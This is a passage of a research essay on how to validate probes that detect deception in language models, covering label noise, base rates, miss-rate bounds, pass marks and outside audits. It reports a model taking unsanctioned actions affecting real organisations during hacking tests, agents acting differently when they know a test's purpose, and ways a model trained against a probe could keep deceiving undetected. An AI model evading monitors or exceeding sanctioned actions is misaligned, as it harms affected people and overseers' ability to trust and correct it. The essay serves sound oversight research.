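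Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried the known-falsehood approach on a large scale. They asked models a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed each possible lie with full information about the case, and about 25% of the labels changed. Some apparent sycophancy, for instance, was random variation in the answers.

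They next fine-tuned Gemma models to say whether a transcript contained a lie, using half of the lie types for training. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only about 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role play.

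These detectors were whole language models, not probes, so the result is indirect evidence about probes, but it is relevant to the text-only baseline. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 with simple prompting and no fine-tuning.

Wrong labels also limit what a score can show. Suppose 10% of the cases labelled "lie" are honest and 10% of those labelled "honest" are lies. Consider every pair made of one case from each label. A perfect detector, which gives every lie one score and every honest answer a lower one, agrees with the labels on 81% of these pairs, ties on 18% and disagrees on 1%. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90. A detector that learned the labeller's mistakes could score higher.

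### Noise and the pass mark

If a probe catches 90 of 100 deceptive conversations, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. But that range assumes the conversations are independent. A hundred variations on four scenarios are closer to four pieces of evidence than to a hundred. The tester should therefore resample whole scenarios, and retrain the probe from different random starts, to see how much the score changes. Chanin's minimum reliable difference serves the same purpose when comparing two tools.

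The pass mark then has to reflect how rare deception is. Suppose 1% of conversations are deceptive, and the probe catches 90% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of honest ones. In 10,000 conversations:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. AUROC would not reveal this, because it doesn't depend on how common deception is. In general, if deception has frequency π, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, then

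share of alarms that are right = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive conversations and falsely flags 1% of honest ones, which is roughly what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured. If one conversation in 100 is deceptive, 49% of the flagged conversations will actually be deceptive. If only one in 10,000 is, that share falls below 1%. This might be acceptable for a probe that selects transcripts for review, but it would be hopeless for one that automatically shuts off a user's access.

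Misses are harder to measure. A probe with a true miss rate of 3% would catch all of 100 independent deceptive cases about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05, so a perfect score on 100 cases doesn't rule out a miss rate near 3%. In general, if a probe misses none of n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. Showing that a probe misses fewer than one case in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 deceptive conversations without a miss.

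Testers should write down the pass mark before they see any results. It might require a detection rate above 80% on every type of lie left out of training, with false alarms on no more than 1% of ordinary conversations. If the mark applied only to the average detection rate, a tool could pass while missing every lie of one type.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this problem for a different kind of test. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2's results on biological risk didn't cross its next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher score would have crossed it. If nobody can answer that beforehand, a company can decide afterward that almost any score is acceptable.

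### The model and inputs in actual use

Researchers often train probes on text that the monitored model didn't write, because that model may rarely produce the behaviour they want to study. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) tested probes for eight behaviours and found that deception probes lost the most AUROC when the subject matter changed. A model's activations while reading someone else's lie may not resemble its activations while producing its own, so the final test should use the model's own responses.

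If a probe is validated only on tests, the behaviour it monitors in production may be different, either better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable production cases. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and giving it the wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

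The tester should therefore run the probe on a sample of real conversations and have people read some of them. Reading the conversations it flags gives an estimate of how many alarms are correct. Estimating how many deceptive conversations it misses requires reading the ones it did not flag. In the example above, only 10 of those 9,415 are deceptive, so a reader would have to read about 940 to expect to find one, and would also have to recognise it as deceptive.

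### Outside repetition and withdrawal

An outside evaluator can test only what the company gives it access to. For example, METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. METR discloses that it used API access and some information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. This arrangement can work for a test of abilities, but checking a probe requires the model's activations, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

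Reviewing documents is even more limited. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's system cards are, but deliberately did not evaluate the models.

The UK AI Security Institute's testing of Mythos 5's hacking abilities offers a better precedent. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute itself reported the behaviour, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later appeared alongside an independent report. To validate a deception probe, an outside team could write its own test cases, keep them secret, run the probe on the company's systems and publish the results whatever they were.

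Certification should also lapse under conditions that everyone knows in advance. For a deception probe, these might include:

- a new version of the model, since training can change the activations that the probe reads;
- a rate of alarms well outside the range seen in validation;
- more missed cases, found by other means, than the agreed miss rate allows;
- any use of the probe's score to train the model.

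If a probe loses its certification, the company could still use it to choose transcripts for people to read, but the company should stop treating the absence of a flag as evidence of safety.

### Four existing proposals

Several proposed standards cover parts of this procedure. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* provides a form for documenting a metric. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework, sets out criteria for judging claims about circuits. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a sequence of tests called Predict-Intervene-Validate. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) call for papers to disclose the assumptions their causal claims depend on.

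| Proposal | What it asks for | What its proposers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cards | The metric's target, assumptions, evidence, failures and ways to game it | One completed card |
| Mechanistic Validity | About 27 criteria under five types of validity | Examples from a circuit project |
| Bugaud | A blind prediction, a causal test and a test in new conditions | The full sequence on small networks |
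| Lin and Liu | The assumptions behind a causal claim, with a test of at least one | Audits of existing papers |

Only Bugaud's proposal has gone through a complete trial with preregistered pass marks. The trial tested a claim about small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The claim concerned parts of their internal state that don't vary with the input. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed. The successful prediction had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, and altering the supposed mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 cases. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale, but by the 3/n rule that result still allows a failure rate of almost 2%.

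That is good evidence that fixed pass marks can reject weak claims. It doesn't show that the method will work for deception in a large language model, because nobody can train 300 new copies of one to check a prediction. A tester could use 300 new conversations instead, but the results would support a claim about that model only.

The completed evaluation card for the deletion score correctly warns about distribution shift, but it wrongly treats a high score as good, and the form has no field for whether higher or lower is better. The card makes problems easier to notice if someone looks for them, but an author can complete every field without running a null baseline or setting a pass mark.

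Mechanistic Validity is more demanding. Its *Design Principles* argues, for example, that nobody can interpret an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48 without results for random directions, an untrained model, other tasks and repeated runs. The framework assigns verdicts such as "causally suggestive" or "mechanistically supported" rather than an overall score, and reserves "validated" for claims that have passed an audit of all five types of validity. This stops researchers from making up for a missing type of evidence with more of another, but they can still run several versions of each test and report the one that passed. Mechanistic Validity therefore goes too far when it claims that the framework can't be gamed.

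Lin and Liu mainly argue that a good score doesn't establish a causal claim unless certain assumptions hold. For instance, swapping activations identifies a mechanism only if the swap doesn't activate a dormant pathway. That assumption failed in Makelov and colleagues' examples. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. They judged that five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two.

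Lin and Liu's larger audit is weaker than it looks. Two people coded 30 papers and recorded no dedicated section in any of them, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. They agreed only 57% of the time on how much each paper disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu attribute the low agreement to papers stating their assumptions unclearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, in which case the audit has a reliability problem.

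None of these trials shows that oversight tools which meet the standard catch dangerous behaviour more often, and the eight-step procedure lacks that evidence too. Null baselines, tests with known answers and repeated measurement have each exposed faulty metrics, but the full procedure is only a proposal.

### The cost of doing all this

Most of the work is in labeling examples and reading alarms. At five minutes each, the 585 alarms in the example would take about 49 hours to read, and a busy service could produce that many every few minutes. Collecting 3,000 independent and convincing examples of deception may be impossible for now, whatever the budget. The evaluation cards proposal raises the concern that authors will resist even filling out a form, and suggests having language models draft the factual fields and introducing the cards at workshops first.

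The amount of testing should depend on the decision the probe informs. A probe that helps researchers choose what to read needs little more than a comparison with a text-only baseline and a check of some of its alarms. The full procedure is justified when a company would act differently because the probe raised no alarm. If the company can't collect enough test cases to support a claim of a low miss rate, it can still use the probe, but it shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as strong evidence that nothing is wrong.

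### Scores that become targets

Once a score is used to certify a tool, people have a reason to improve the score, and they can do so without cheating. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a useless probe, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team needs to test its final choice on cases it didn't use to make that choice.

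Training a model to lower the probe's score is more dangerous. The score would fall if the model deceived less, but it would also fall if the model kept deceiving in a way that left different traces in its activations. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* suggests that lie detectors could help to train models if they proved robust to this pressure, but concludes that the research isn't yet advanced enough. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) devotes a section to the risks of contamination or "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become unreliable when people optimise for it.

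A company can reduce the risk by keeping some test cases, and at least one probe, away from everyone who trains the model. This protection weakens with use, because managers who keep rejecting models that fail the hidden test and releasing those that pass are selecting for models that pass it, even if training never uses the score. The outside team then has to write new cases, and each new set requires more labelled examples of deception.
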